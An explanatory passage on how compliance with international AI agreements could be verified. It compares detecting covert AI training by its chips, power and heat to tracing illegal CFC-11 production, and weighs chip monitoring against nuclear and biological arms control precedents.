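Training an AI model releases no distinctive substance into the air, but it requires chips, buildings and electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country.

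Heat and electricity demand are less specific evidence than CFC-11. After 2010, a large new source of the gas was itself evidence of a violation. But new heat or electricity demand, even on a large scale, could come from a data centre that trains a forbidden model, one that answers customers' questions, or an ordinary factory.

A covert AI project could also produce a much weaker signal than illegal CFC-11 production, which raised global emissions of the gas by as much as 25%. The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario has computing power equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips, or 0.25% of the world's total of 200 million. Investigators could not detect it as an unexplained increase in the world's AI computing unless their measurements were extraordinarily precise. They would have to find the site or trace the missing chips.

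Smaller projects would be even harder to find. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a cluster of 10,000 needs about 14 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. A 16-chip cluster, which their draft treaty would leave unmonitored, needs about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home.

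AI systems leave public traces only when they act outside their developer's computers, as OpenAI's agents did on the wiki. A state could train and use a forbidden model without connecting it to the internet.

China's later controls on CFC-11 may be a better guide for AI than the air measurements. Officials sent supervisors to all 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product, and planned to make automatic monitoring of their output compulsory from 2020. The equivalent for AI is chips, which should be easier to monitor at the source because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. But a CFC factory has to keep buying carbon tetrachloride, which gives inspectors repeated chances to notice, while a covert AI project can buy its chips once and use them for years. Monitoring that starts after the purchase may therefore come too late.

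*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation includes finding secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private information, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. If better methods make dangerous training possible with a few dozen chips, the problem will look more like verifying the ban on biological weapons.
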